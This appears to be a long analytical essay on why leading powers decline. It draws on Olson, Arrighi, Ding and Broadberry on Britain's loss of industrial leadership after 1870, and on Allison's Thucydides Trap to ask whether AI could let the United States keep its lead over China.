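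In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson blamed interest groups. Trade unions, cartels and professional associations take a long time to organize, so a country that has been stable for generations has many more of them. Each does better by fighting for a bigger share of national income than by trying to increase that income. Suppose a group that receives 1 percent of national income wins a privilege worth £10 million, and the privilege costs the whole economy £50 million. The group bears only £500,000 of that loss. When many groups do this, the economy becomes slow to adopt new methods and to move workers and money into new industries.

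Olson's best evidence was that West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain after 1945. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had swept away many of their old interest groups, while Britain's had survived. But both countries also had more ground to make up after the war, so they would have grown fast whatever had happened to those groups. Thompson questioned whether interest groups cause decline or only become more active once it has begun. Old industries can also hold back new ones without any lobbying, because suppliers and infrastructure are set up for the old ways of working and investors avoid declining regions. Thompson gave the Pittsburgh steel industry as an example.

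In *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) make a broader version of this argument. They think each era rewards particular institutions as well as particular industries, and that failing to adjust to a new era is "the norm, rather than the exception". Countries that did adjust often succeeded by luck, because their existing institutions happened to suit the new conditions. Mazarr and colleagues describe their work as a subjective judgement based on research. Most of the failures they list, such as the Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union, were never the world's leading power, so they are better evidence about great powers in general than about leaders.

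Arrighi argues that as competitors crowd into trade and manufacturing, the leading power's capitalists earn less there and move their money into lending and speculation. For a while this makes the leader look richer than ever. But much of the money goes to the places where production is growing fastest, so the old leader ends up financing its successor. In the eighteenth century, for example, Dutch investors bought large amounts of British government debt, which helped Britain pay for its wars and its navy. Because falling profits prompt the turn to finance in Arrighi's account, that turn may be a symptom of decline as much as a cause. Interest from abroad can also keep a former leader comfortable for a long time.

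A state that hoped to use AI to hold on to its lead would have to deal with seven possible causes of decline:

1. **Imitation.** Other countries learn the leader's methods and compete away its profits.
2. **Free riding.** The leader pays for international order while others benefit and invest what they save.
3. **Leapfrogging.** A new technology pays in a lower-wage country before it pays in the leading one.
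4. **Squeezed investment (Gilpin).** Protection and consumption take a growing share of national income.
5. **Overstretch (Kennedy).** Commitments abroad cost more than the economy can sustain.
6. **Interest groups (Olson).** Organized groups defend their shares of income and slow down change.
7. **The turn to finance (Arrighi).** Capital moves from production into lending, often to a rising rival.

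## Why did Britain lose its industrial lead after 1870?

In 1870 Britain was the world's leading industrial country, but by 1913 the United States had clearly passed it. Between those dates, the second industrial revolution brought cheap steel, synthetic chemicals, electricity and, finally, motor vehicles. British inventors did much of the early work. In 1856 Henry Bessemer patented a converter for mass-producing steel, and William Perkin made the first aniline dye in London. In 1884 Charles Parsons demonstrated a practical steam turbine, which later drove most large power stations. Other countries then benefited more from these inventions than Britain did, and historians still disagree about why.

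### How far did Britain fall?

The size of Britain's fall depends on which total its share is measured against. The best-known estimates, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, cover all the world's manufacturing, including goods made by hand. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduces them. Ding uses Walt Rostow's estimates of world industrial production, which give Britain a much larger starting share. In the table below, the shares for dyes, electrical goods and cars each refer to a single industry.

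| Year | Share of what | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | World manufacturing (Bairoch) | 22.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| 1900 | World manufacturing (Bairoch) | 18.5% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| 1870 | World industrial production (Rostow) | 32% | 13% | – |
| 1913 | World industrial production (Rostow) | 15% | 16% | 36% |
| 1913 | World output of synthetic dyes | – | over 85% | – |
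| About 1913 | World exports of electrical goods | – | about 50% | – |
| 1914 | World output of motor vehicles | – | – | over 90% |

Britain's share falls by almost half between Rostow's figure for 1870 and Bairoch's for 1900, but part of that drop is probably because the two use different world totals. Bairoch's total includes hand production in countries such as China, which still had 12.5 percent of world manufacturing in 1880. Figures from Fordham University use a third total, and put Britain at 14.0 percent and Germany at 17.7 percent in 1913. The sources agree that Germany had passed Britain in total output by then, but disagree on by how much.

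The German figure for electrical goods is a share of exports, not output. American firms sold most of their electrical equipment at home, and the United States used far more electricity than Germany.

Britain's decline was relative. By Fordham's figures, British industrial production doubled between 1865–1874 and 1905–1913, while German production quadrupled. American steel output rose from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912.

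Much of the American lead in total output came from having more people. On Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which Macmillan also reproduces, the United States stood at 126 in 1913, Britain at 115 and Germany at 85. The United States made more than twice as much as Britain in total but only about 10 percent more per person. Once Americans were as productive as Britons, British firms could not have kept Britain ahead in total output.

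Output per worker is a better test of whether something went wrong in Britain. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry (2001), in *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990*, put the American level in 1870 at about 90 percent of the British level and dated the overtaking to the 1890s. By 1911, according to figures Ding cites, the American level was about 18 percent higher than the British. German output per worker rose from about 60 percent to about 75 percent of the British level and did not pass it until the 1960s. The dates are not settled, and Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, in *Changing economic leadership*, concluded from new comparisons for about 1910 that the United States overtook Britain earlier than the standard data suggest.

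### Which parts of the economy did the overtaking come from?

Broadberry found that American manufacturing workers already produced much more than British ones in 1870, and that the ratio was about the same in 1913. The change happened outside factories, although most explanations of British decline focus on them. Broadberry and Irwin, in *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century*, traced the American lead in industry back to at least 1840. Britain was ahead overall because it led in services and had relatively few farm workers. About half of American workers were in farming in 1870, and farm workers added much less value than factory or office workers.

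A country can overtake another in average output per worker without becoming more productive in either farming or other work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a farm worker in either country produces 50 units a year, while other workers produce 100 in Britain and 120 in the United States. If half of American workers and a fifth of British workers are on farms, the average is 85 in the United States and 90 in Britain. If the farm share then falls to 30 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Britain, the American average rises to 99 and the British average to 95.

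Americans also improved their position in services. Broadberry's *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000* identifies the key change as the "industrialisation" of services, in which businesses learned to handle large volumes at low margins.

In about 1907, output per worker in manufacturing was about the same in Germany as in Britain, but it varied by industry. *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (Broadberry and Burhop, 2007) estimates that, with Britain at 100, Germany scored 139 in metals and engineering, 114 in chemicals, 82 in textiles and clothing, and 67 in food, drink and tobacco. Germany's overall score was 105, or about 99 after adjusting for some of the German data being a year or more newer. The matched industries employed less than a third of manufacturing workers in each country, so a small gap either way could be an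 error. A newer index of German output, which the paper also tests, gives Germany a somewhat larger lead from the 1870s to the 1890s.

British manufacturing as a whole did not fall behind in efficiency between 1870 and 1913, but it lagged in some of the new heavy industries, so the traditional explanations have to be judged mainly on how well they account for that lag.

### Did British businesses fail?

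The historian David Landes argued that British manufacturers had grown complacent, keeping to the methods that had made their families rich while German firms hired scientists and built new industries. Critics' main example was the "basic process" for making steel, which two Englishmen, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, developed in the 1870s. It let steelmakers use iron ore that contained phosphorus, and German firms adopted it on a huge scale while British firms were slow to use it.

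In *Economic Maturity and Entrepreneurial Decline*, McCloskey tested this charge on its strongest example by asking whether British firms would have made more money using the phosphoric ores, how fast their customers' demand was growing, and how their productivity compared with that of American steelmakers. McCloskey concluded that British ironmasters had chosen sensibly and performed about as well as their rivals. Ding's evidence supports this conclusion. British mills specialized in open-hearth steel, which was better and more expensive, and in 1890 they made about four times as much of it as Germany. They also turned cheap steel imported from Germany into better steel for export.

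In *Victorian Britain Did Fail*, the economic historian Crafts (1979) disputed McCloskey's defence of British firms. Broadberry and Burhop found that German iron and steel workers produced 38 percent more than British ones in about 1907, but they mostly compared physical output, which may understate what British workers achieved if their steel was worth more per ton. McCloskey's defence is also limited because, in the leapfrogging model, firms can each make the right choice and still leave their country behind.

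The business historian Alfred Chandler blamed the way British firms were organized. He argued that Britain relied on "personal capitalism", in which families ran their own companies, while American and many German firms practised "managerial capitalism", in which salaried managers ran large plants and sales networks. This explanation fits the German lead in metals and chemicals, where large plants had big advantages, but not textiles or food, where British workers were more productive than German ones. Any harm from family ownership was therefore limited to some industries.

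### Schools, savings, tariffs and coal

General schooling does not explain the American lead. Average years of education per worker rose by about the same proportion in Britain and the United States between 1870 and 1929, and in 1913 the average British adult had more years of primary and secondary schooling than the average American. But according to Ding, the United States had 14,130 engineering students in 1906, about ten times as many as Britain, and the number of American engineering schools rose from 6 in 1862 to 126 in 1917. Germany was strongest in science. In 1890 it produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research and had twice as many academic chemists as Britain. The question is whether Britain's lag behind Germany in chemists mattered more than its lag behind the United States in engineers.

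Britain invested heavily abroad, and some historians think this starved British industry of capital. Broadberry doubts it, because if British factories had lacked money for machines, their productivity should have fallen behind, and overall it did not. Workers in finance were also highly productive. Between 1870 and 1913, shipping, trade and finance brought in net income from abroad worth about 7 to 9 percent of British GDP.

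Free trade doesn't clearly explain Britain's lost lead either. Britain let foreign goods in freely while other countries taxed British ones, at average rates in 1903 ranging from 3 percent in the Netherlands to 131 percent in Russia. Tariffs and cartels may have helped German heavy industry by making large investments less risky. But Germany also protected its farmers, which kept people in low-productivity work on the land. In Britain, cheap imported grain pushed farmers towards more valuable livestock and dairy products and freed workers for factories and offices. When Britain finally adopted a general tariff in 1932, its economy grew no faster than it had in the 1920s, although the world slump makes that a poor test.

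Another explanation is that Britain was slow to adopt electricity because it already had steam power, gas lighting and plenty of coal. It mined 230 million tonnes of coal a year in 1900–1904, against Germany's 157 million. In 1912 it generated about a fifth as much electricity per head as the United States and half as much as Germany. But the United States also had plenty of cheap coal and electrified fastest of all, so coal cannot be the whole reason.

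The argument is stronger when applied to old equipment. The economist Thorstein Veblen pointed out in 1915 that British railways kept using small goods wagons because the track, sidings and loading equipment all suited them. Bigger wagons would have been cheaper to run, but only if everybody changed at once. Even a machine that didn't have to fit with others was worth keeping until running it cost more than buying and running a new one. This would slow the adoption of new methods even if nobody had made a mistake.

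### New industries or machine tools?

Thompson and other long-cycle writers connect Britain's decline to slow growth in the leading sectors of the time: steel, chemicals, electrical goods and cars. They argue that Germany and the United States captured these new industries and their profits. Steel is their best evidence, since German and American output both passed Britain's by the early 1890s, about when the United States took the lead in output per worker.

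The other industries were too small or grew too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain in the 1890s. American chemical output was worth $92 million in 1905, compared with about $330 million for tobacco. The United States had 8,000 cars in 1900, and its car industry became the world's largest only in about 1904. Electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth in output per head between 1899 and 1929, but 0.98 points a year in the 1920s.

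No single country monopolized the inventions either. Ding counted where firms first introduced 29 major innovations in the four industries between 1850 and 1914. Germany had nine, the United States and Britain six each, France five, and other countries three. The list is short, and some innovations mattered far more than others, but it gives no evidence that the United States won by inventing more than Britain. In 1892 British electrical engineers passed a resolution praising their countrymen's inventiveness but complaining that practical use of electricity in Britain was "in a backward condition".

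Ding attributes the American overtaking of Britain to machine tools, which are machines that cut and shape metal, such as lathes and milling machines. American factories used specialized machine tools to make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them with little or no filing by hand. This method began in gun-making and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Toolmakers made each industry's solutions available to the others. Brown & Sharpe, for example, sold its early universal milling machines to 27 firms making products from ammunition to jewellery, and to 31 other toolmakers.

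British machine tools were as good as American ones or better, but Americans used them more widely, as British engineers touring the United States had already noticed in the 1850s. In 1907 American manufacturers used more than twice as much machine power per hour worked as British or German ones. The number of American workers who might use machine tools rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. British firms began to accept American methods only in the 1890s, and reluctantly. Ding attributes the delay to a shortage of ordinary mechanical engineers rather than of scientists. In the United States, counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialized decades later, which supports this explanation.

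American productivity growth was also broad, as Ding's theory predicts. Industries that roughly match the leading sectors supplied only 29 percent of it between 1899 and 1909. But broad growth could have many causes, and Ding acknowledges that it does not by itself show that machine tools were responsible.

Broadberry's findings fit neither account well. If machine tools had carried the United States past Britain, the American lead in manufacturing should have grown between 1870 and 1913, but it stayed about the same. Machine tools explain well why American factories were already more productive, and they may have helped farms and railways too, through better reapers and locomotives, but they do not explain why American services caught up. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said the theory addresses only how technology drove a country's rise, in cases where it did.

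The evidence favours Ding on who gained from the new technologies. Germany dominated dyes and electrical exports but did not catch Britain in output per worker, while the United States, which applied technology more widely, overtook Britain. The main evidence against him is steel, along with Germany's high productivity in metals and chemicals, which helped make Germany a formidable military power even though it was poorer than Britain.

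A country that leads in inventing AI could see others gain more from it, as Britain did with dyes and turbines. The British case is a poor guide to how fast that would happen. The universal milling machine dates from 1861 and, like the electric generator, took decades to spread its effects across American industry. That gave Britain's rivals time to train engineers and Britain time to respond. If AI spreads much faster, or does some of the engineering needed to adapt it, both the leader and its followers would have less time. No AI policy would remove the two advantages that did most to put the United States ahead of Britain in total output, a larger population and millions of farm workers who could move to better-paid jobs.

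## Can a leading power renew itself through new industries?

Long-cycle writers count Britain as the world's leader twice, first because of its trade with Asia and America and then because of its cotton, iron and railways. Some scholars doubt that these were two separate terms, but Whiteneck (1998), in *Creating British Global Leadership*, treats them as separate and calls Britain "the only case of a world leader succeeding itself". If that is right, Britain is the best available evidence on whether another leader could do the same.

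### How Britain changed industries

Rennstich (2005), in *Chaos or ReOrder?*, sees a shift in British power from controlling trade between distant economies to controlling production at home. Cotton cloth shows the change most clearly. The English East India Company used to buy cloth in India and ship it to Europe, leaving production to local contractors. In Bengal in the 1750s it replaced the contractors with its own agents, who gathered the work into specialized centres. Then machines made it cheaper to produce cloth in Britain. By the 1830s British mills had largely replaced the Indian centres, and cloth was moving from Europe to Asia instead.

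Rennstich calls this kind of renewal a "phoenix cycle". Leaders usually miss the next set of industries because the firms and institutions that benefited from the old ones resist change. Rennstich argues that resistance was weaker in Britain because the new industry helped the old one. Expanding factories gave merchants more goods to ship and finance, and merchants could invest their profits in British mills instead of a rival's. By this argument, a leader can renew itself only if the new industries develop within its borders. But some British producers did resist. In 1721 the wool trade persuaded Parliament to ban most printed cottons. The ban lasted until 1774 and may have helped British cotton firms by keeping Indian cloth out while they learned.

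Whiteneck puts more weight on diplomacy. Britain's factories needed raw materials and foreign customers, so from the 1740s its governments cut some import duties and negotiated trade agreements with most European powers. Many included a most-favoured-nation clause, which required each side to treat the other's goods as well as those of any other country. Spain, Portugal, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and France accepted such clauses along with lower duties and equal rights for merchants. France and Denmark also signed treaties with other states, but none of those cut duties on particular goods. By Whiteneck's figures, Britain's trading community accounted for 54 percent of world trade before 1792.

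Whiteneck argues that these ties helped Britain build the coalitions that beat France between 1792 and 1815. Spain, Portugal, Russia and the Ottoman Empire all fought France for at least part of that time. But Prussia fought France for eight years without any such agreement with Britain, and Spain was France's ally for much of the period. Britain and France themselves went to war in 1793 despite the treaty they had signed in 1786. Fear of French armies probably did more than trade to unite the coalitions.

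The wars helped Britain in other ways. The British navy blockaded France's overseas trade while British merchants opened new markets in India and China. Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of Europe from 1806, but failed. In Thompson's "twin peaks" account, such victories help the leader to innovate again. But by the dates in *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, the cotton industry had been growing fast for almost thirty years before the fighting began, so the wars cannot have caused the switch from trade to industry. They did weaken Britain's competitors just before railways and steam took off.

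### Did the United States renew itself?

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to take the lead. Japanese firms had caught up in steel and cars, and by the late 1980s they sold about half of the world's semiconductors, while American firms sold less than 40 percent. Rennstich observes that the only challengers ever to take over were those that built something new, rather than doing the same things as the leader but better. Japan mostly improved on products that Americans had pioneered.

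American firms regained the largest share of chip sales in 1993. They had largely given up memory chips, where Japan was strongest, and concentrated on microprocessors, software and later the Internet. Much of the growth came from young firms on the west coast, far from the old industrial cities of the Midwest. Ding attributes the recovery to the wide use of computers across the economy and to universities that trained large numbers of software engineers. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year over the following decade. In Japan, output per worker barely grew between 2000 and 2021, even though the country spent more than 2.5 percent of its output on research.

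In *The New Economy, the Leadership Long Cycle, and the Nineteenth K-Wave* (2002), Rennstich argued that the Internet was the latest leading sector and that Americans would probably lead the world economy for a second time. Rennstich later added that the American lead in digital networks grew out of earlier strengths in mass production, aerospace and microelectronics, much as British industry had grown out of British trade. American investors could also move their money from old firms to new ones without sending it abroad.

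The forecast has held up well for the industry itself but less well for the economy as a whole. According to *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley 2025), American firms capture more than half of the world's high-tech profits and Chinese firms barely 6 percent. But the surge in productivity faded, and China's GDP, measured in dollars, rose from 12 percent of America's in 2000 to 70 percent in 2020. The information industries restored the American lead over Japan while China was catching up.

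Japan was also an easier challenger to outcompete than China would be. It had half as many people as the United States, so each Japanese worker would have had to produce about twice as much as an American for Japan to match American total output. It relied on American protection, and its property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s. South Korean firms then took much of its memory-chip business.

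Thompson is more cautious than Rennstich and says only that the United States "may be going through a third" wave, with no guarantee of a fourth. Britain had four waves, and the wars against France came between the third and the fourth. If the American sequence followed the British one exactly, a global war would come between the information industries and the next American wave. Thompson also thinks it possible that no single lead economy will follow, and that several countries might each develop new technologies on their own timetable.

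### Which conditions for renewal hold now?

HCSS, a Dutch research institute, writes in its description of a study by Mazarr and two co-authors for the Pentagon that few great powers have recovered after declining from their peak. It adds that the United States now faces this challenge. Writers on renewal have proposed several conditions for success, and the United States meets some better than others.

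Institutions are the hardest to judge. Mazarr and colleagues think a country needs to lead in its era's main sources of growth and have a social contract that its people accept as fair. The United States still has many of the strengths that helped it in the 1990s, including a vigorous private sector. But in an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley said that the country had been able to attract immigrants "at least up until now" and that slow growth was feeding political polarization. By Beckley's figures, the share of Americans who trust their government has fallen from nearly 80 percent in the 1960s to about 20 percent. Low trust does not rule out renewal, since the information industries grew quickly when trust was already well below its peak, but it makes large national projects harder for a government to fund.

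The United States clearly has new firms and plenty of capital to fund them. It is less clear whether the country has the kind of opening that Rennstich thought let Britain renew itself. Britain's switch from trade to industry and the United States' switch from industry to digital networks each let a new centre grow beside the old one without threatening it much. AI is another digital industry, so on Rennstich's theory established software companies have more reason to defend what they already sell. So far many of them have invested heavily in AI instead.

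The United States has gone from importing energy to being the world's top producer, and Beckley notes that its energy prices are far below its rivals'. Low prices matter if a new technology needs cheap energy to reach a mass market. But Thompson suggested that a country heavily committed to oil might be slow to change, just as Britain's commitment to coal made it slow to adopt electricity. China makes more solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles than the rest of the world combined. Thompson expected the move away from fossil fuels to take most of this century, which would make a change of leader less likely in the meantime.

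Victory in a global war is the condition that the United States cannot sensibly try to meet, because with nuclear weapons, a war on the scale of 1914–1945 might leave no winner with an intact economy. Such a war may not be essential, since the information industries grew without one, although the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 did remove America's main military rival.

### Are there any rising powers left?

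A leader can also stay ahead because no other state is rising fast enough to pass it, which Beckley argues is now the case. In his account, rising powers are a product of the Industrial Revolution, when new technology raised output per person, populations boomed, and railways and steamships let states move huge armies. All three forces have weakened. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has appeared since.

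The population forecast is the firmest part of the argument, because most of the workers of the next 25 years are already alive. Over that period, Beckley expects the working-age population to grow by about 8 million in the United States and to shrink by about 240 million, almost a quarter, in China. India's workforce will keep growing into the 2040s, but nearly 90 percent of its young people lack essential literacy and numeracy. Countries that lost great wars used to recover within a generation because they had many young people, and Beckley doubts that a defeated country could do so now.

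Beckley also thinks China is weaker than its factories make it look. China needs two to three times as much capital as the United States to produce each unit of output, and its total debt exceeds 300 percent of GDP. Only a third of its working-age adults have finished high school, compared with about 70 percent in South Korea and Taiwan when they were at China's income level. Property once made up nearly 30 percent of the economy, and its collapse has wiped out an estimated $18 trillion of household wealth since 2020. By Beckley's figures, China's GDP fell from 70 percent of America's in 2020 to 64 percent in 2024.

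That last comparison depends on the measure. Beckley uses dollars at market exchange rates because they show what a country can buy abroad, but inflation in the United States, falling prices in China and a weaker Chinese currency make China's economy look smaller. According to official figures adjusted for price changes, China's economy grew by more than 20 percent between 2020 and 2024 and America's by about 15 percent. Beckley himself says China makes a third of the world's goods, which would matter a great deal in a long war.

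Mandle compared China's rise with Germany's before 1914 and reached a less reassuring conclusion for the United States. China is gaining on every measure of power faster than imperial Germany did, and the United States is losing ground on more measures than Britain was, although its lead over its rival is still wider than Britain's was. Mandle doubts that China will come close to parity in the coming decades, and so largely agrees with Beckley on whether it will overtake the United States. But Germany fought Britain for four years without first overtaking it in output per worker. Beckley accepts this danger and argues that powers whose growth is slowing tend to spend more on their armies and make more threats.

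Beckley's population argument also assumes that output will keep depending on the number of workers. If machines could do much more of the work, a shrinking workforce would hold China back less, and a slow-growing one would hold the United States back less.

### What would AI have to do?

For AI to count as a renewal in the long-cycle sense, American firms would have to dominate the new industry, and the industry would have to speed up growth in the whole American economy, not just make a few companies very profitable. If Ding is right, American businesses would also have to use AI more widely or more effectively than businesses elsewhere.

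Beckley doubts that AI will have so large an effect. Some forecasters expect it to raise world output by 30 percent a year, but Beckley says most economists expect it to add about one percentage point to annual growth. In a McKinsey survey, roughly 80 percent of firms using generative AI reported no material effect on their profits. These figures date from 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. But businesses have to reorganize around the new tools, so Beckley's argument that the large gains may take decades, as they did with electricity, still applies.

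Even one extra percentage point of annual growth would matter if only the leader got it. Suppose the leader produces 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while its rival produces 65 and grows by 4 percent.

| Effect of AI on yearly growth | Leader | Rival | Years until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | About 22 |
| One point for the leader only | 3% | 4% | About 45 |
| One point for both | 3% | 5% | About 22 |
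| Three points for the leader only | 5% | 4% | Never, while the difference lasts |

A one-point advantage doubles the length of the lead, but the advantage disappears if the rival learns to use AI equally well. A three-point advantage would keep the rival behind for as long as it lasted. The lead would therefore be permanent only if other countries never caught up in AI, or if the leader also won every important industry that came after it. Britain neither stopped other countries from catching up nor won every later industry, and its second set of industries kept it ahead for only several more decades.

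## Why did the United States replace Britain without a war between them?

The United States ended Britain's second period of leadership without a war between them. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of case summaries from a Harvard project led by the political scientist Graham Allison, dates the American lead in GDP to the early 1870s. By 1916 the American economy was bigger than the whole British Empire's. Political leadership changed hands more slowly. Between 1895 and 1956 Britain gave way in a series of disputes, at first over borders and a canal, and later over its navy and currency.

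### What Britain gave up

In 1895 the United States intervened in a dispute between Britain and Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. It cited the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of opposing European interference in the Americas, and demanded arbitration. Britain answered that the doctrine did not bind it. President Grover Cleveland then asked Congress to pay for an American team to determine the border, which implied that the United States might enforce the result. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and in January 1896 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility". Britain then agreed to arbitration, and in 1899 the arbitrators awarded it most of the disputed land. But by agreeing to arbitration, Britain also seemed to accept the United States as the judge of disputes in the region,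 according to Teaching American History, an educational website.

The two countries next settled their rivalry over a canal across Central America. In 1850 they had signed a treaty to contain that rivalry, in which each promised not to control such a canal alone, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Britain released the United States from that promise in 1901. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hay-Pauncefote Treaty* summarises the new agreement, which let the United States build, fortify and control the canal and let British ships use it on equal terms. The Boer War was tying down the British army in South Africa at the time. A fortified canal would let the American fleet move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, so Britain was also conceding naval control of the Caribbean.

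The dispute over the Alaskan border mattered more to Canada than to Britain. Canada wanted a port on the inlets leading to the Klondike goldfields. President Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to the area and agreed only to a tribunal with three members from each side. In 1903 the one British judge voted with the three Americans against the two Canadians. The historian Anne Orde, whom the Belfer Center quotes, concludes that by the end of that year Britain had accepted American supremacy in the western hemisphere through concessions "for which the United States made no return".

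The navy came to the same conclusion. British policy was to have as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, but the Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the calculation. In 1901 the minister in charge of the navy warned that the Americans could easily afford a fleet larger than Britain's. Three years later the navy's professional head called it "an utter waste of time" to prepare for war with the United States, because Britain would certainly lose.

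Britain formally gave up its naval supremacy at the Washington conference of 1921–22. EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference* gives the agreed ratio of large warships for the United States, Britain and Japan as 5:5:3. Britain still had as much naval tonnage as the rest of the world combined. But its empire needed fleets in three oceans, so an equal total left it weaker than the United States in any one of them. Britain accepted because it could not afford a naval arms race. The security scholar Kori Schake, in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, quotes the judgement that the conference worked because the Americans threatened to outbuild Britain and bankrupt it. The United States also objected to Britain's alliance with Japan, and Britain gave it up.

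The Second World War turned this weakness into dependence on American supplies. In 1940 Britain gave the United States 99-year rights to bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana and received fifty old destroyers. From 1941 it relied on Lend-Lease, under which the United States supplied weapons and food without immediate payment. In return Britain promised to work towards ending the tariff preferences that tied its empire together.

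The United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, when Britain owed other countries more than £3 billion. In 1946 it lent Britain $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, on condition that Britain soon let holders of pounds change them freely into dollars. Britain lifted its currency controls in July 1947, but so many people sold pounds that it had to restore the controls within about five weeks.

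After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. The United States opposed the attack and refused to help Britain support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain withdrew its troops by the end of the year. It had found that it could no longer fight a sizeable war against American wishes, and the United States had made this clear without threatening to use force.

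### Why did Britain keep giving way?

The political scientist Christopher Layne argued in *Kant or Cant* (1994) that strategic calculation settled the Venezuela crisis. Layne was testing the theory that democracies do not fight each other. If shared democracy had kept the peace, neither government should have been willing to threaten the other, but Cleveland did so with strong support in Congress. In Layne's view, Britain backed down because it had several hostile powers to worry about and no ships to spare. The Admiralty's later advice fits this explanation, as does Prime Minister Salisbury's regret that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War to cut the United States down to a manageable size. He added that "two such chances are not given to a nation". Britain might have acted differently if it had thought it could win.

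Having an enemy closer to home made British concessions to the United States more urgent, but Britain also made them without one. Germany is the usual explanation for why Britain was short of ships, and a good one from about 1900. In 1902 the minister in charge of the navy was convinced that Germany was building its new fleet for a war against Britain. But Britain gave way over Venezuela two years before Germany passed the first of the laws that created that fleet, when France and Russia were the bigger naval worry. It also gave way at Washington after Germany had lost its navy.

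Geography is a better explanation across the whole period. The American disputes concerned distant places that Britain could lose without endangering itself, whereas a German victory on the continent would have put a hostile power across the Channel. Canada was almost impossible to defend, and Britain had no possible allies in the western hemisphere. This explains why Britain resisted Germany and accommodated the United States. It explains less well why the Americans asked for so little, since they could probably have taken Canada by 1900 but did not try.

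Schake argues that the two societies had come to see themselves as alike. Britain had extended the vote, the United States had abolished slavery and was acquiring colonies, and both were industrial trading nations. Britain helped the United States defeat Spain in 1898. The political scientist Srdjan Vucetic puts more weight on race, arguing that a belief in a common Anglo-Saxon identity made war seem like fratricide. These feelings were real, but they do not match the timing of conflict and peace. Both countries had elected governments in 1895 and still came close to war. Schake dates the end of the special feeling to about 1920, and no war followed. Some British politicians, including the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, also counted the Germans as racial cousins. Chamberlain proposed an alliance with Germany and the United States in 1899, but Britain's ally from 1902 was Japan. Identity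 better explains why Britain later treated American power as a source of help against Germany.

Power transition theorists expect trouble when a dissatisfied state catches up with the leading one, and they attribute this peace to the United States being satisfied. It had grown rich in a trading world that the British navy protected, so it had little reason to overturn the rules. But the United States did want important changes, including naval parity and an end to Britain's imperial tariffs, and Schake calls it "a revolutionary power" that remade the order once it was in the lead. It is hard to judge whether a state is satisfied without looking at whether it went to war. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021), the political scientist Steve Chan complains that scholars usually apply the label "revisionist" after a war, to countries that fought against the scholars'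 own side.

Britain therefore yielded mostly because of calculation and geography, and American restraint kept Britain's losses small enough to accept. Schake thinks the outcome depended on so many coincidences that future changes of dominant power are unlikely to be peaceful.

The transition was peaceful only between these two countries. Britain and the United States fought two world wars on the same side against Germany, and those wars did more than any American demand to end British leadership. They used up Britain's foreign assets and left it in debt to the United States. Without the wars, American growth would still have made Britain the smaller power, but Britain might have kept its empire and its currency's standing for longer.

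### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison uses "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, after Thucydides's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. Allison's project lists sixteen such cases since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s. The idea has spread well beyond universities. Xi Jinping reportedly raised it with Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Enough About the 'Thucydides Trap' Already*, a column that rejects it.

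Critics mainly object to how Allison chose the cases. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says that the project tried to include every case since 1500, so that there would be no sample to bias. Chan points out that it leaves out many peaceful ones. In recent decades Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's overtook those of all five of these countries. These nine overtakings happened without a war. Adding them would lower the share of cases that ended in war from 12 in 16 (75 percent) to 12 in 25 (48 percent). Chan also thinks the Spanish–American War belongs on the list, which would make the share 13 in 26.

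These revised figures are no more reliable than Allison's. Most of the added countries were American allies, or had nuclear weapons, or both, so their peaceful overtakings are not independent cases. The percentage depends on who draws up the list. The Belfer Center admits that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so it is hard to say when a power is rising or which power is ruling.

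Sorting the cases by pairs of countries is also a problem for the First World War, which Allison lists as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. The United States had passed Britain long before, as the Oxford scholar Rosemary Foot notes in Jackson's roundtable *Is War with China Coming?*, so these were not the two strongest states. Several historians think German leaders feared Russia more than Britain. Foot also asks why Allison left out Japan's economic challenge to the United States in the 1980s, which many Americans at the time saw as a greater threat than the Soviet Union.

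Using war as the only outcome also hides differences. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project suggested measuring the quality of relations between the two states instead. On that measure, Britain and the United States would move from near-war in 1896 to alliance in 1917, whereas Allison's list records only "no war".

Allison accepts that sixteen cases are too few to support general laws. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, replies that Allison still used them to argue that war between the United States and China was "more likely than not". The cases help show how particular wars began and how governments avoided others, but they do not give the odds of a future war.

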